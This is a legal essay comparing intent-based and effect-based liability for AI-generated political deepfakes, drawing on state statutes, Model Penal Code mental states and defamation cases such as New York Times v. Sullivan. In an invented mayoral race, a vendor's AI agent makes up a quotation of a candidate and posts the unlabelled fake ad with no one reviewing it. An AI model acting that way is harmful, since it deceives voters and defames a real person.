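# Intent-based and effect-based liability for machine-generated political content

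## Who takes part in making an AI political ad, and how the law assigns blame

Laws can assign liability for deceptive political content based on intent or effect. Under an intent-based rule, liability depends on what a person intended, knew or consciously risked. Under an effect-based rule, it depends on what the content did, or would do, to viewers, candidates or voting, regardless of its maker's state of mind. Fraud, defamation and election law have long mixed the two. The choice matters more now that campaigns use AI to make deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

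These ads are no longer rare. In August 2026 Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, said she wanted to take advantage of corruption, which she had never said (Walker, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, 2026). By early September the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads from that election cycle that campaigns and groups had made or enhanced with AI, at a cost of nearly $80 million. About seven in ten carried no AI disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). The count includes harmless uses of AI, so it is weak evidence of how common deception is. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and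 Weber, 2026) looked beyond paid ads to the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. It found that detectable AI content rose significantly over the period and that the campaigns using it often did not disclose it.

### The parties

Many election laws are written for a single speaker who writes a message, knows what it says and wants voters to hear it. A synthetic ad can involve five parties, possibly none of whom wrote or watched it.

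The developer trains the model. Its staff know roughly what the model can do and what people are likely to misuse it for, but they know nothing about any particular mayoral race. The tool provider offers the model to users as a product, such as a voice-cloning or advertising service. It may keep customers' prompts and finished files and run filters over both, but its staff seldom look at them. Filters can miss misuse when no single word in a request would trigger them. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) cites a test in which asking an image generator for grinning politicians, sad children and a pizza shop was enough to evoke a well-known political conspiracy theory.

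The consultant, or vendor, turns the campaign's wishes into instructions and picks the tools. The campaign pays and stands to gain. It also knows the opponent's record better than anyone else in the chain, so it is the most likely to spot a false quotation if someone there watches the ad. The distributor may be a platform, a broadcaster, a telephone carrier or a voter who shares the clip. Distributors often know the least, and the Communications Act of 1934 bars US broadcasters from censoring the ads of legally qualified candidates, as Walker, Schiff and Schiff point out.

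Nobody can fine or jail the model, so if a law requires a guilty mind, a court has to find it in one of these parties.

### What a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove

Lawyers divide a wrong into parts called elements. The criminal law textbook from Lumen Learning lists an act, a mental state (*mens rea*), the occurrence of both at the same time, causation, harm, and the surrounding circumstances that the law specifies. Causation and harm are elements only of crimes that require a bad result. Homicide, for example, requires that the defendant caused a death. A witness commits perjury by knowingly lying about something that matters to the case, even if the jury believes none of it. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Key facts checklist* gives much the same elements for English law, grouping conduct, circumstances and consequences separately from the mental state.

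Each element of liability can exclude someone involved in the ad, beginning with the prohibited act. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* forbids a person to distribute materially deceptive media or to agree with another person to distribute it. This wording may cover a campaign that hires a vendor to post such an ad, but it does not seem to cover a company that merely trained the model. The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (May 2026) is much broader, covering anyone who creates, uses or disseminates a deepfake. It exempts broadcasters on certain conditions, and online services that already have immunity under Section 230, the federal statute that shields them from liability for what other people post.

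Michigan's ban applies only in the 90 days before an election and only to media produced with AI, while Maryland's definition also includes "other digital technology". In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Gardner and Cleland (2026) object to all statutes of this kind on the grounds that a narrow definition of AI lets a liar tell the same lie with another tool, while a broad one starts to catch ordinary photo editing. Michigan's wording runs the first risk and Maryland's the second, though Maryland limits it by also requiring a realistic false depiction that an ordinary person would take as real.

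The mental state must also accompany the act. Suppose a campaign posts an ad in good faith on Monday and learns on Tuesday that a quotation in it is false. The campaign had no guilty knowledge when it posted the ad. Leaving the ad up is an omission, and both textbooks treat an omission as criminal only where the person had a legal duty to act. Whether a campaign or platform has that duty depends on the statute or a contract.

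Causation is the hardest element to prove for political speech. Voters see many messages and counter-messages over months, and Walker, Schiff and Schiff conclude that researchers can rarely trace a political harm to one deepfake. Their best example of a visible effect is from outside elections, when the US stock market dipped after a fabricated video of a bombing at the Pentagon. A law that required proof that an ad changed votes would therefore almost never produce a conviction, which partly explains why legislatures write "reasonably likely" instead.

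### Criminal, civil and regulatory liability

The same ad can lead to criminal, civil or regulatory proceedings. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and the penalty may be prison. In a civil case, an injured person, or sometimes a public body, asks a court for money or for an order to stop (an injunction). In a regulatory case, an agency investigates and can impose fines. In Oregon, for example, election officials are investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who ran for Congress, under a 2024 law that requires campaigns to label AI-generated ads. Lockwood says the state is censoring him, as Hill (2026) notes in *First Look*, an Oregon Public Broadcasting newsletter. Louisiana uses both regulatory and criminal penalties. Its ethics board can fine the makers of unlabelled AI-voice calls up to $2,500 for a first violation, and local district attorneys can prosecute over unlabelled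 ads that damaged a candidate's reputation or deceived voters, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

States also differ on who can bring a case. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that in most states the depicted candidate can sue whoever paid for the ad. Some states, such as California, let anyone sue to get an ad taken down, and in Maryland only the state can enforce the deepfake law.

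The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. Most civil suits require a preponderance of the evidence, which Public.Law's *standard of proof*, quoting the US Courts' glossary, puts at "50 percent plus". Some require clear and convincing evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence*, a jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, defines this as a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires this even when the accused is a child in juvenile court. A New York judge had used the lower civil standard to find that a 12-year-old boy committed larceny.

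These standards are hardest to meet for the mental state, because no one can observe what another person knew. To convict under Michigan's statute, a prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the media was false. To win an injunction, a candidate or voters' organisation must prove the same knowledge by clear and convincing evidence. The statute also rules out preliminary injunctions, which courts issue before a full trial, so a candidate who sues three weeks before the vote will probably not get an order until after it, if she gets one at all.

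### Three questions inside most statutes

A purely intent-based law would punish someone who posted a fake to trick voters, even if it fooled nobody. A purely effect-based law would hold a person liable for posting a fake video that viewers would take as real, even if that person believed it was genuine. Most actual statutes combine the two, and the simplest way to read them is to ask separately whether the person knew the content was false, what they wanted it to do, and what it did or was likely to do.

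| | Michigan | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person know it was false? | Must know that the media falsely represents the person shown | Must act knowingly or with reckless disregard |
| What did they want it to do? | Harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and change votes by deceiving | Any of several aims, among them influencing how someone votes |
| What did it do? | Both results must be reasonably likely | Harm to a voter, potential voter or petition must result, unless the person intended it |

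Both states also require that the fake look real to a reasonable or ordinary person, which is a test of effect. The mental state a law requires can be, from most to least culpable, purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence, and the effect it requires can range from a deceptive appearance to likely harm to actual harm. Some states require only negligence. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* finds that some states require proof of an intent to deceive, while others penalise distributors who "knew or should have known" that the content was fabricated.

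Maryland requires an intent to influence how people vote. Every campaign ad has that purpose, so the requirement excludes hardly any campaign, and guilt depends mostly on knowledge. Michigan requires an intent to deceive, which excludes far more campaigns.

Summaries of a law can easily confuse what someone intended with what resulted. *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024), a staff table published by the Montana Legislature, describes a heavier Minnesota penalty for violations that "result in violence or bodily harm". *Deepfakes in Elections*, a set of slides by Kuckuk (2025) for the National Conference of State Legislatures, says that prison time can be greater where the deepfake was "intended to incite violence". These may be two summaries of the same clause, but they state different rules. A prankster whose video set off an unforeseen riot could face the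 heavier penalty under the first rule but not under the second.

Researchers who catalogue deepfakes make a similar division. Walker and colleagues built a database that records whether the person sharing a fake presented it as real, the purpose of the communication (satire, say, or damage to a reputation), and the harm that news outlets reported. They concede that coding the purpose takes subjective judgement, which a jury also needs when it decides intent.

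### An invented ad

In a hypothetical race for mayor of an American city, one campaign hires a vendor that uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The campaign manager tells the vendor to make forty short ads about the opponent's record and post the ones that test best. The vendor passes this instruction to the agent unchanged.

The agent writes scripts, generates the videos using a second company's service, which runs on a third company's model, and tests the drafts on small online audiences. It then posts the highest-scoring videos on a social media platform. One shows the opponent at a lectern saying that she will close two fire stations, which she has never said. The video looks and sounds real, carries no AI label, and starts running three weeks before election day. Nobody at the campaign, the vendor, the two technology companies or the platform watched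 it before it ran.

The manager had asked for ads about her record and had neither requested nor forbidden invented quotations. He knew that no one would review the ads before they went out, and he certainly wanted her to lose votes. No one can say whether the ad changed the result, but there is some evidence of its effect, which most cases lack, because the agent picked this video for how strongly it had worked on test viewers. It is still unknown whether the vendor's staff had seen the agent make up quotations on earlier jobs, which could matter a great deal.

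### How many states have such laws

No US federal statute sets a baseline for election deepfakes, so liability depends first on the state. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures, which does research for state lawmakers, counted 31 states with election deepfake laws, according to a Kansas Press Association article. California and Texas passed the first in 2019, and most of the others date from 2024 or later.

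Twenty-eight of the 31 states have disclosure rules, which allow synthetic content if it carries a prescribed label. Michigan is included because its law, though worded as a ban, allows content with a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as most of the other text. Colorado and Utah require more detail, such as who made the deepfake and when, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Nearly all the labelling laws that Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed apply only to "materially deceptive" content, so an obvious cartoon usually needs no label.

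The other three states, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibit certain deepfakes even if they are labelled. Maryland's ban applies all year, while those in Minnesota and Texas apply only for a set period before an election. Wiley Rein's lawyers identify a further type of law, which overlaps with these counts, in Montana and Virginia, where a candidate can sue over an unauthorised AI imitation much as a trademark or copyright owner would.

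Other trackers give slightly different counts. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, gives Ballotpedia's total as 33 states, four of which ban the content even when it is labeled. MultiState also counts four bans, with Oregon as the fourth. But the Lockwood investigation concerns a duty to label, and Kuckuk's slides list Oregon among the disclosure states, so the lower figure looks right.

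By August, courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws on free speech grounds, leaving 29 such laws in effect. In September, a federal judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

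## Intent: purpose, knowledge and recklessness

The deepfake laws of Texas and Minnesota use phrases such as "with intent to" and "knows", which each state's criminal code defines. Many state codes draw on the *Model Penal Code*, a template published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. It replaced confusing older terms with four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

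### Four levels of fault

Suppose four people on a campaign each post the same fake video, in which the opponent says she will close two fire stations. The consultant who ordered the video posts it because he wants voters to believe she said it. He acts with purpose, because that result is his conscious aim. The digital director knows the video is fake and posts it only because the consultant told her to. She does not care whether anyone believes it, but she is practically certain that some viewers will, so she acts with knowledge.

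A press aide gets a video from an anonymous account, notices that the lips do not match the words, and suspects a fake, but posts it anyway because a debate starts in an hour. He is reckless because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the video is fake. A volunteer shares the same video, believing it is real, without noticing that the account it came from publishes only AI parodies. She may be negligent, because a reasonable person would have noticed.

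Whether the volunteer is negligent depends on how serious her lapse was. Under the *Model Penal Code*, failing to notice a risk is criminal negligence only if it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. In an ordinary civil suit, a smaller lapse is enough. The aide and the volunteer did the same thing, with the same effect on viewers, but under a statute that requires recklessness only the aide is guilty, because only he noticed the risk.

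Proof of a higher level of intent also counts as proof of the lower ones, so a prosecutor who can show purpose need not separately prove knowledge or recklessness. A defendant usually gains nothing by showing that the purpose was conditional. For example, a manager who tells staff to post a fake only if the polls tighten has the same purpose as one who tells them to post it tonight.

### Substantial certainty and wilful blindness

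Tort law, which covers civil wrongs, defines intent more broadly. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, quote the standard American summary of the rule, under which the law treats a person who goes ahead knowing that a result is certain or substantially certain to follow as having wanted it. In a civil suit, the digital director intended to deceive viewers. In a Texas criminal court she probably did not, because the Texas *Penal Code* defines intent as a "conscious objective or desire" and treats awareness that a result is reasonably certain as knowledge, one level below intent.

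Courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha copied a fryer made by its competitor SEB. It chose a model sold overseas, which it knew would carry no US patent markings, and did not tell the attorney who checked for patents that its product was a copy. The Court held that a jury could treat this as knowledge of the patent.

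Wilful blindness requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The justices took the doctrine from criminal law, reasoning that people who know enough to blind themselves "in effect have actual knowledge", as quoted by the law firm Day Pitney. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, did not accept wilful blindness as a substitute for the knowledge that the patent statute requires.

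Vendor staff who have seen their AI agent invent quotations on earlier jobs probably meet both requirements if they switch off the log that records where each quotation came from. If they just never open the log, they probably don't, however careless that is. The *Model Penal Code* is stricter. Under it, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge even without a deliberate step, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist.

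### Knowledge of what?

A claim that someone acted "knowingly" or "with intent" has to specify which fact the person knew or which result they intended. The manager in the hypothetical mayoral race wanted his opponent to lose votes, but he did not know that one of the ads contained a made-up quotation. He therefore has the mental state for a statute that requires only an intent to influence the election, but not for one that requires knowledge of the falsehood.

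Lawyers who follow the *Model Penal Code* match a mental state to each element of an offence, a method that the treatise chapter *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* calls elemental. Statutes often leave gaps, which the code fills with default rules. If a statute names one mental state without distinguishing among the elements, that state applies to all of them. If it names none for an element, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. The Texas code has a similar default.

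A mistake is a defence if it rules out the required mental state. The volunteer who thought the video was real has a complete defence to a charge that requires knowing it was fake. But ignorance of the law is normally no defence, so the digital director cannot escape liability by showing that she had never heard of her state's deepfake statute.

### The Texas and Minnesota statutes

The Texas ban is in section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code* and has not changed since 2019. The Minnesota ban, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, was passed in 2023 and amended in 2024. It remains in force. In February 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to suspend it, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026).

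| Element | Texas | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Creating the video and causing its publication or distribution | Disseminating the fake, or agreeing to |
| Medium | Video only | Video, sound, photographs and other images |
| Knowing it is fake | Not stated | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| Intent to deceive | Required when the video is made | Not required, but a reasonable person must take the fake as real |
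| Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Required | Required |
| Consent of the person shown | Not mentioned | Must be absent |
| Period | 30 days before an election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or once absentee voting has started |

Both statutes require an intent to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". Almost every campaign meets this requirement, as it would Maryland's similar one, and so do most yard signs and many ordinary voters' political posts. The clause excludes a few people, such as a swindler who uses a fake governor to sell worthless investments and does not care who wins. It mostly separates election cases from other kinds of fraud, and does little to separate honest campaigners from dishonest ones.

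The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, said much the same in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024). Stafford, a Democratic activist, had sent text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. Prosecutors charged him under a neighbouring subsection of 255.004, which made it a crime to misstate the source of a campaign message and contained the same intent clause. The court struck that subsection down, writing that "influencing elections is the essence of political speech", so the clause would cover even a reminder to vote in Saturday's primary. Judge Yeary argued in dissent that the subsection, read narrowly, punished only dishonest claims about a message's source. On either view, some element other than the intent clause has to narrow the law.

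Minnesota's version is broader still. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions*, a person acts "with intent to" cause a result if they want that result or believe that the act, if successful, will cause it. A comedian who posts a realistic fake of a senator for laughs, expecting that she would lose votes if it spread, has the required intent in Minnesota but might not in Texas, because hurting the senator was not his objective.

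The intent to deceive narrows the Texas offence more than any other element, but the legislature oddly placed it in the definition of a "deep fake video", which must be "created with the intent to deceive" and appear to show a real person doing something that never happened. The intent must therefore exist when the video is created, and the same person must both create the video and cause its publication. These requirements fit a lone prankster much better than a campaign that divides the work.

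Suppose a satirist makes a fake video of a candidate with a parody label, and ten days before the election a rival campaign posts it as real footage. The campaign intended to deceive, but the video does not meet the statutory definition because its maker, the satirist, did not. If the campaign cropped out the label, a prosecutor might argue that it had created a new video. That argument is much weaker if the campaign left the clip alone and added a false caption.

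If a vendor makes a deceptive video and gives it to a campaign that knowingly posts it, a prosecutor would probably have to argue that the vendor "caused" the publication, or use the rules on secondary liability to connect the vendor to it. If an AI agent made the video without instructions about its content, perhaps nobody intended to deceive when it was created.

*H.B. No. 2795*, a 2025 bill by Talarico, would have fixed part of this, but it is not part of the current code. It moved the intent to deceive from the definition to the offence and covered anyone who "causes to be created" a deepfake, which would have included a campaign that ordered one from a vendor. The campaign that passed off someone else's parody might still have escaped liability, since it did not cause anyone to create anything. The existing wording matters in current disputes, such as the 2026 complaint by Vikki Goodwin,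 a candidate for lieutenant governor, against her opponent Dan Patrick. *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) reports that Patrick's spokesman called the videos "an obvious parody".

Minnesota avoids the problem because its offence is disseminating a fake, whoever made it. The offence does not require intent to deceive, so a campaign that shares a clip it knows is fake, hoping viewers will take it as a joke, still meets every mental element. Its defence would have to concern the clip's effect, by showing that no reasonable person would believe it.

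What the person knew about the clip therefore matters most in Minnesota. The 2023 law covered anyone who "knows or should have known" that the item was a deepfake made without consent, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024). That negligence test would have put the volunteer at risk of liability. In 2024, as MultiState notes, legislators replaced it with reckless disregard, which exposes the press aide who noticed the lips to liability but not the volunteer.

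The statute's current text does not attach any mental state to the lack of consent. A staffer who knows that a clip is synthetic but sincerely believes that the person shown agreed to it is therefore guilty on a literal reading. Under the default rule in the *Model Penal Code*, the prosecutor would have to prove that she was at least reckless about consent, and a Minnesota judge might well read a similar requirement into the statute.

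The statute's text also shows that Kuckuk's slides described the heavier penalty more accurately than the Montana table did. That penalty, up to 364 days in jail, requires an "intent to cause violence or bodily harm", so the prankster who did not foresee the riot would face the ordinary maximum of 90 days. Candidates risk more under another provision, which makes a convicted candidate for state or local office forfeit the nomination or the office.

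### Actual malice

The phrase "reckless disregard" is best known from American defamation law. A public figure who sues over a false statement must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, the plaintiff does not have to prove spite, and proving spite alone is not enough.

The rule comes from New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a case about a full-page political advertisement that supporters of Martin Luther King had bought in the newspaper. The advertisement contained several small errors about how the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award. It reasoned that people who argue freely will make errors, and that critics of officials would keep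 quiet if they had to guarantee every fact.

In New York Times v. Sullivan, the newspaper's files contained reports that contradicted an ad it had published. The Court held that this did not prove knowledge, because Sullivan had to show a guilty state of mind in the employees responsible for publishing the ad. The same reasoning applies to a technology company that stores millions of prompts and videos. A plaintiff who finds the fake on its servers has not shown that anyone at the company knew about it.

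In St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), the Court held that a speaker is reckless only if he in fact had serious doubts about whether the statement was true, and that a failure to investigate does not prove he had any. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read out on television a union member's answers to his questions. The answers falsely implicated a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, in corrupt payments. The Court ruled for St. Amant even though he had not checked the answers.

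Asking whether a speaker had real doubts protects true criticism better than asking whether the speaker took reasonable care. Under a reasonable-care test, jurors decide after the event how much checking the speaker ought to have done, and jurors who dislike the speaker may demand a great deal. A cautious critic would then stay silent even about things that are true. The justices admitted that the real-doubts test gives publishers a reason not to inquire. To limit this problem, they described evidence from which a jury could infer doubts: a story the speaker invented, one based entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or one so improbable that only a reckless person would repeat it.

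A jury could make the same inference about someone who posts a chatbot's account of an opponent's scandal, knowing that the chatbot often makes things up. Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that users could not yet reasonably rely on such output, though better models might change that. If the tools do become reliable, users will have less reason to doubt them, and actual malice will be harder to prove in the rare case where a tool invents a quotation.

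Legislatures have used the same standard for deepfakes. As Meneses noted in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), California's first election deepfake law, which took effect in early 2020, barred people from distributing deceptive media of a candidate "with actual malice" in the 60 days before an election. Defamation requires the claim to be false, whereas Minnesota's deepfake law requires the recording to be false. Suppose a candidate wrote in a letter that she would close two fire stations, and an opposing campaign generates a video of her saying so at a lectern. She would probably lose a defamation suit because the substance is true, but the video could still be an illegal deepfake because she never gave the speech.

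### The federal ban on misrepresentation

Federal election law has its own intent-based rule against fraudulent misrepresentation, section 30124 of title 52 of the US Code. It prohibits candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, according to *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), published by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. It also prohibits anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

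In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to make rules on AI in campaign ads. The commissioners declined in September 2024 and instead adopted an interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), which confirms that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses, including AI. According to its text, the rule does not bind the commission or the public and creates no new duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* describes the rule as a clarification of existing law.

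The ban therefore remains narrow. Cooksey, who chaired the commission at the time, argued that it had no legal authority to prohibit deliberately false AI content in campaign ads. The statute targets lies about who is speaking. A typical deepfake ad falsifies the opponent's words but ends with the sponsor's name, so it is at least doubtful that a campaign running one pretends to speak for its opponent. The clause about damaging another candidate also covers only candidates, their employees and agents, and organisations they control, so an independent group that made the same ad would fall outside it. Since the statute concerns federal campaigns, it would not apply to the invented mayoral race.

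### The case for requiring intent

The argument for an intent-based rule has three premises: people deserve punishment only for wrongs they chose, a law should give fair warning, and an honest mistake in political debate should not be an offence. Each supports some kind of mental element, though not always the one legislators have written.

The premise about blame is the oldest. The consultant and the volunteer posted the same video, and it misled the same number of people. Most of us think the consultant did something much worse, and a conviction that ignored the difference would misrepresent the volunteer's culpability. Criminal codes reflect this view. Under the *Model Penal Code* and the Texas Penal Code, a crime normally requires a culpable mental state even when the statute does not mention one.

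Intent is hard to prove, though less so than critics of intent-based liability often suggest. Few campaigns write down that they plan to deceive voters, and those that avoid doing so may escape while less careful ones are held liable. But jurors routinely infer intent from conduct, as the jury in the fryer case could from what Pentalpha did not tell its lawyer. AI may also help prosecutors, because a consultant who used to give instructions by telephone now types them into a tool that may keep them.

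A better objection is that the premise covers only punishment. The *Model Penal Code* drops the culpability requirement for "violations", its category for minor offences that do not carry prison. An order to label a video or take it down does not make anyone a criminal. If the volunteer's clip is fake and voters believe it, her innocence is a good reason not to jail her, but not to leave the clip online.

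A test of knowledge gives fairer warning than a test of effect, because a speaker can usually tell whether she knows that a video is fake but can only guess whether it is "reasonably likely" to change votes. The intent-to-influence clause gives no such warning, because everyone in politics meets it. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals complained that such a clause leaves citizens dependent on the leniency of prosecutors.

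Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, criticises offences modelled on the *Model Penal Code* more generally. He argues that their definitions of recklessness and negligence help a court decide whether a particular person deserves blame, but do not tell anyone in advance which risks the law prohibits. A campaign lawyer in Minnesota, for example, knows that her client must not recklessly disregard whether a clip is a deepfake, but not how many checks are enough. Courts would normally settle this over time, but Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that there has been almost no litigation about which uses of AI these laws cover. The laws therefore give clear warning to people who know that a clip is fake, but only vague warning to those who suspect it.

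American courts rely most on the third premise, about honest mistakes. People who fear punishment for an error will say less, including less that is true. Justice Kagan gave this reason in Counterman v. Colorado (2023), which allows a state to punish a threat only if the speaker had some awareness that the statement was threatening. A campaign volunteer who shares thirty clips a day cannot verify each one, and under a negligence rule the safest course would be to share none.

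Critics object that the rule rewards ignorance. Under the St. Amant test, a publisher who never checks is less likely to be liable than one who checks, develops doubts and publishes anyway. AI makes it easy to remain ignorant in this way. The manager in the invented race got forty ads without reading a single script or being lied to by anyone. Ayres and Balkin argue that the reason for protecting human speakers does not extend to programs, which have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They would hold the people who design and deploy AI to objective standards such as reasonable care. But they would also expect end users to take reasonable steps to verify a model's output before publishing it, which would put the burden back on the volunteer.

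The intent-based approach also covers some people who did not know the truth. Recklessness covers those who suspected it, and wilful blindness covers those who took steps to avoid learning it. Neither covers a manager who never considered the question.

Legislators can also use notice to establish knowledge. Texas law prohibits a person from knowingly continuing to use an ordinary political ad that lacks the required disclosure, and it presumes that they know once the state ethics commission has told them in writing. The Texas deepfake ban has no such clause. If it did, a campaign would be presumed to know that a video was a deepfake once officials had told it in writing, though some voters would already have seen the video.

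## Effect: appearance, likely harm and actual harm

An effect-based rule can hold the manager in the invented mayoral race liable even though he never considered whether any of his forty ads contained a made-up quotation. How easily it does so depends on what the legislature means by an effect. American statutes use at least four tests: whether the fake would look authentic, whether it is likely to do harm, whether it actually did harm, and whether it lacked a label that would have warned viewers.

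### What a complainant must prove

Hawaii's deepfake law, Act 191 of 2024, relied partly on appearance. It covered only media that "would cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe" that the person shown had said or done something (quoted in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, 2026). A complainant had to show that the person never said or did it and that a reasonable viewer would believe they had, but not that any voter had been deceived. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the law down in January 2026, so it is now useful only as an example of drafting.

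Michigan also requires likely harm, which includes votes changed by deception. A complainant there has to persuade the court that harm is likely, which depends on the audience and the date as well as the video. The same fake might fail the test if it reaches forty people in August but pass if it goes to every household in the last week of the campaign. Hawaii set a lower bar, under which the speaker only had to recklessly disregard a "risk" of harm, and a candidate could ask for an injunction if the fake was likely to injure her.

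In Maryland, a prosecutor who cannot prove that the defendant intended harm must show actual harm, which usually means identifying a real voter, a real injury and a causal link between the fake and the injury. The case is fairly clear if a voter stayed at home because a deepfake of an official told him that his polling station had closed. It is much harder to prove harm to a voter who changed his mind about a candidate after watching a fake, because he would have to say how he would have voted without it.

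To fine a caller under Louisiana's rule on AI-voice calls, the state's ethics board must establish that the call used an AI voice without disclosing it, but not that the call misled anyone. Legislators use the missing label as a stand-in for an effect on listeners, assuming that an unlabelled fake will mislead people and a labelled one will not.

### Strict liability, negligence and the reasonable viewer

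None of these tests determines how much fault the law requires. Strict liability requires none. For example, the owner of an escaped tiger must pay for the damage it does, however good the cage was. Before New York Times v. Sullivan, American libel law was similar, and a newspaper that printed a false and damaging statement could owe damages even if its staff had checked it carefully.

Suppose one campaign has two people check every ad against the opponent's record, but they miss a forged recording from a trusted local reporter and the campaign runs it. A second campaign checks nothing and runs the same recording. Strict liability covers both campaigns, while negligence covers only the second, because it took no care.

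The reasonable-viewer test is easy to confuse with negligence because both involve an imaginary reasonable person. In negligence, the court asks what precautions that person would have taken in the maker's place, whereas under the reasonable-viewer test it asks what she would believe when watching the recording. The two campaigns' ads are equally deceptive under this test because the care taken in making them is irrelevant. A careless campaign may even escape liability if its fake has obvious flaws, such as a candidate with six fingers and a melting lectern, because nobody would believe the video was real.

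A legislature can combine the reasonable-viewer test with any level of fault, as Hawaii did with recklessness. If a statute contained the test but no mental state, and a court did not read one in, liability would be strict.

### Four hard examples

| Example | Would it look real? | Is it likely to do harm? | Can a complainant prove actual harm? | Does it break a label rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
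| A deepfake that fools nobody | No | Possibly | Rarely | Usually not |
| A true statement in a cloned voice | Yes | Yes, though the words may do most of it | Rarely | Yes, if unlabelled |
| A flattering fake | Yes | Yes, to a rival | Rarely | Yes, if unlabelled |
| A labelled fake that still persuades | Depends on whether viewers notice and believe the label | Yes | Rarely | No |

The deepfake ads that Vikki Goodwin complained about in Texas showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas", as Walker reported. If no sensible viewer would take such a video as real, the appearance test would not catch it. It may still hurt her. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), argues that people who see a public figure doing something bad may think worse of that person even when they know the footage is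 synthetic. A rule based on harm alone would catch this ad, but it would also catch every effective political cartoon, so the rule needs a test of deception as well.

Courts should be wary of assuming that a joke is obvious. In a case brought by the Babylon Bee, a satirical site, Hawaii's lawyers argued that satire, by definition, cannot mislead a reasonable viewer. The judge disagreed, noting that readers had mistaken the site's headlines for real news.

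**A true statement in a cloned voice.** Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran a hyperrealistic ad that combined real and inaccurate statements from his opponent, James Talarico, according to Walker. An ad that used only the real statements would still fail the appearance test, because it would show a speech that Talarico never gave. He might also lose votes, but perhaps only because voters learned what he thinks, and no law should repair that loss. To isolate the harm done by the fake, a court would have to compare people who saw the video with people who heard a narrator read the same words. Michigan's wording comes closest to requiring this comparison, since votes must change through deception. A label seems a sufficient remedy for most ads of this kind.

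Dawn O'Brien, the other plaintiff in the Hawaii case, wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green. Out of context, the image appears to help Green, but O'Brien is a critic of his and expected that her posts might put voters off him. The same image could win votes in one state and lose them in another, so a test of likely harm, unlike an appearance test, requires evidence about the audience.

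The judge predicted that candidates would sue only over fakes that hurt them, so in practice the law would be used against critics. This is mostly right, since people are unlikely to complain about being shown in a fake that helps them. But a rival who lost votes to a false endorsement would have a reason to sue, and Hawaii's law allowed her to.

A disclosure rule generally permits a labelled fake, no matter how many votes it changes. Under the bans in Maryland and Minnesota, a defendant could still argue that no reasonable person would believe a video marked as fake. The strength of that argument depends on how viewers respond to labels, which researchers have tested.

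### How well people spot political deepfakes

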